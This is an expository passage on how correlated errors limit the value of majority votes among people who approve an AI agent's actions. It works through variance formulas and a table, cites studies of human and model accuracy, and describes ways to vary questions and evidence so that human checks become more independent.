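A majority of five judges is right 84% of the time only if their mistakes are independent. Correlated errors, which several judges make together because they share a cause, can remove most of this benefit. Suppose *n* judgments each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

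The average of *m* independent judgments has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

| Correlation *r* | 5 judges are worth | 25 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for majority votes.

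People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because they may all receive the same misleading question. Suppose 25% of an agent's questions are misleading, and people answer 90% of the clear ones correctly but only 10% of the misleading ones. Each person is right 70% of the time overall, but the correlation between two people's errors on the same question is 0.57, which is the variance of accuracy across questions (0.12) divided by 0.7 × 0.3.

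A majority of five people is right on 99% of the clear questions and 1% of the misleading ones, or 75% overall. Adding more people can't raise this above 75%. When all five agree, they are still wrong a quarter of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong only 1.4% of the time when they agreed. An anchor that everyone sees in the request could have the same effect as misleading wording.

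Majority voting still helped on average in the study by Xu and colleagues. Without any help from the model, individuals answered 43.5% of 952 questions correctly, and majorities of three got 49.9% right. But on 60 conversations from one of the deception tests, individuals and majorities were both right 73.3% of the time. If people's errors had been independent, majorities would have been right at least 82% of the time. Sixty conversations are too few to be sure, but the result is what we would expect if the same conversations fooled most people.

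People's errors differ from a model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of groups of people and those of a model, and 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. By the formula, a group of people and a model together count as about 1.4 independent judges, and the two models as 1.25. So an agent probably gains more from having people check its work than from having another model do it.

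It is harder to know which answer to trust when Sonnet and people disagree. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78%. The selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested did slightly worse, on average, than always using the more accurate source.

An agent could make people's errors less correlated by varying the question. If five people each received a separately written version, and each version had its own 25% chance of being misleading, their errors would be independent again and the majority would be right 84% of the time. Krishna and colleagues did something similar by showing each worker the images in a different order.

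An agent seeking approval could ask some people "Should I go ahead?" and others "Should I stop?" A habit of saying yes would then count for the action in one group and against it in the other. If most people in both groups say yes, the wording probably influenced them more than the action did, and someone should look at the case more closely.

However, rewording can't correct a fault in the agent's understanding. An agent that has overlooked a supplier's new bank details will leave them out of all five versions. Varying the evidence would help more, for instance by showing one person the invoice, another the user's original instruction and a third the supplier's record in the accounting system. But the agent shouldn't then go by majority vote, because the person who saw the changed bank details might be the only one to object and would be outvoted. The agent should stop and check the new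 fact, however many people said yes without seeing it.
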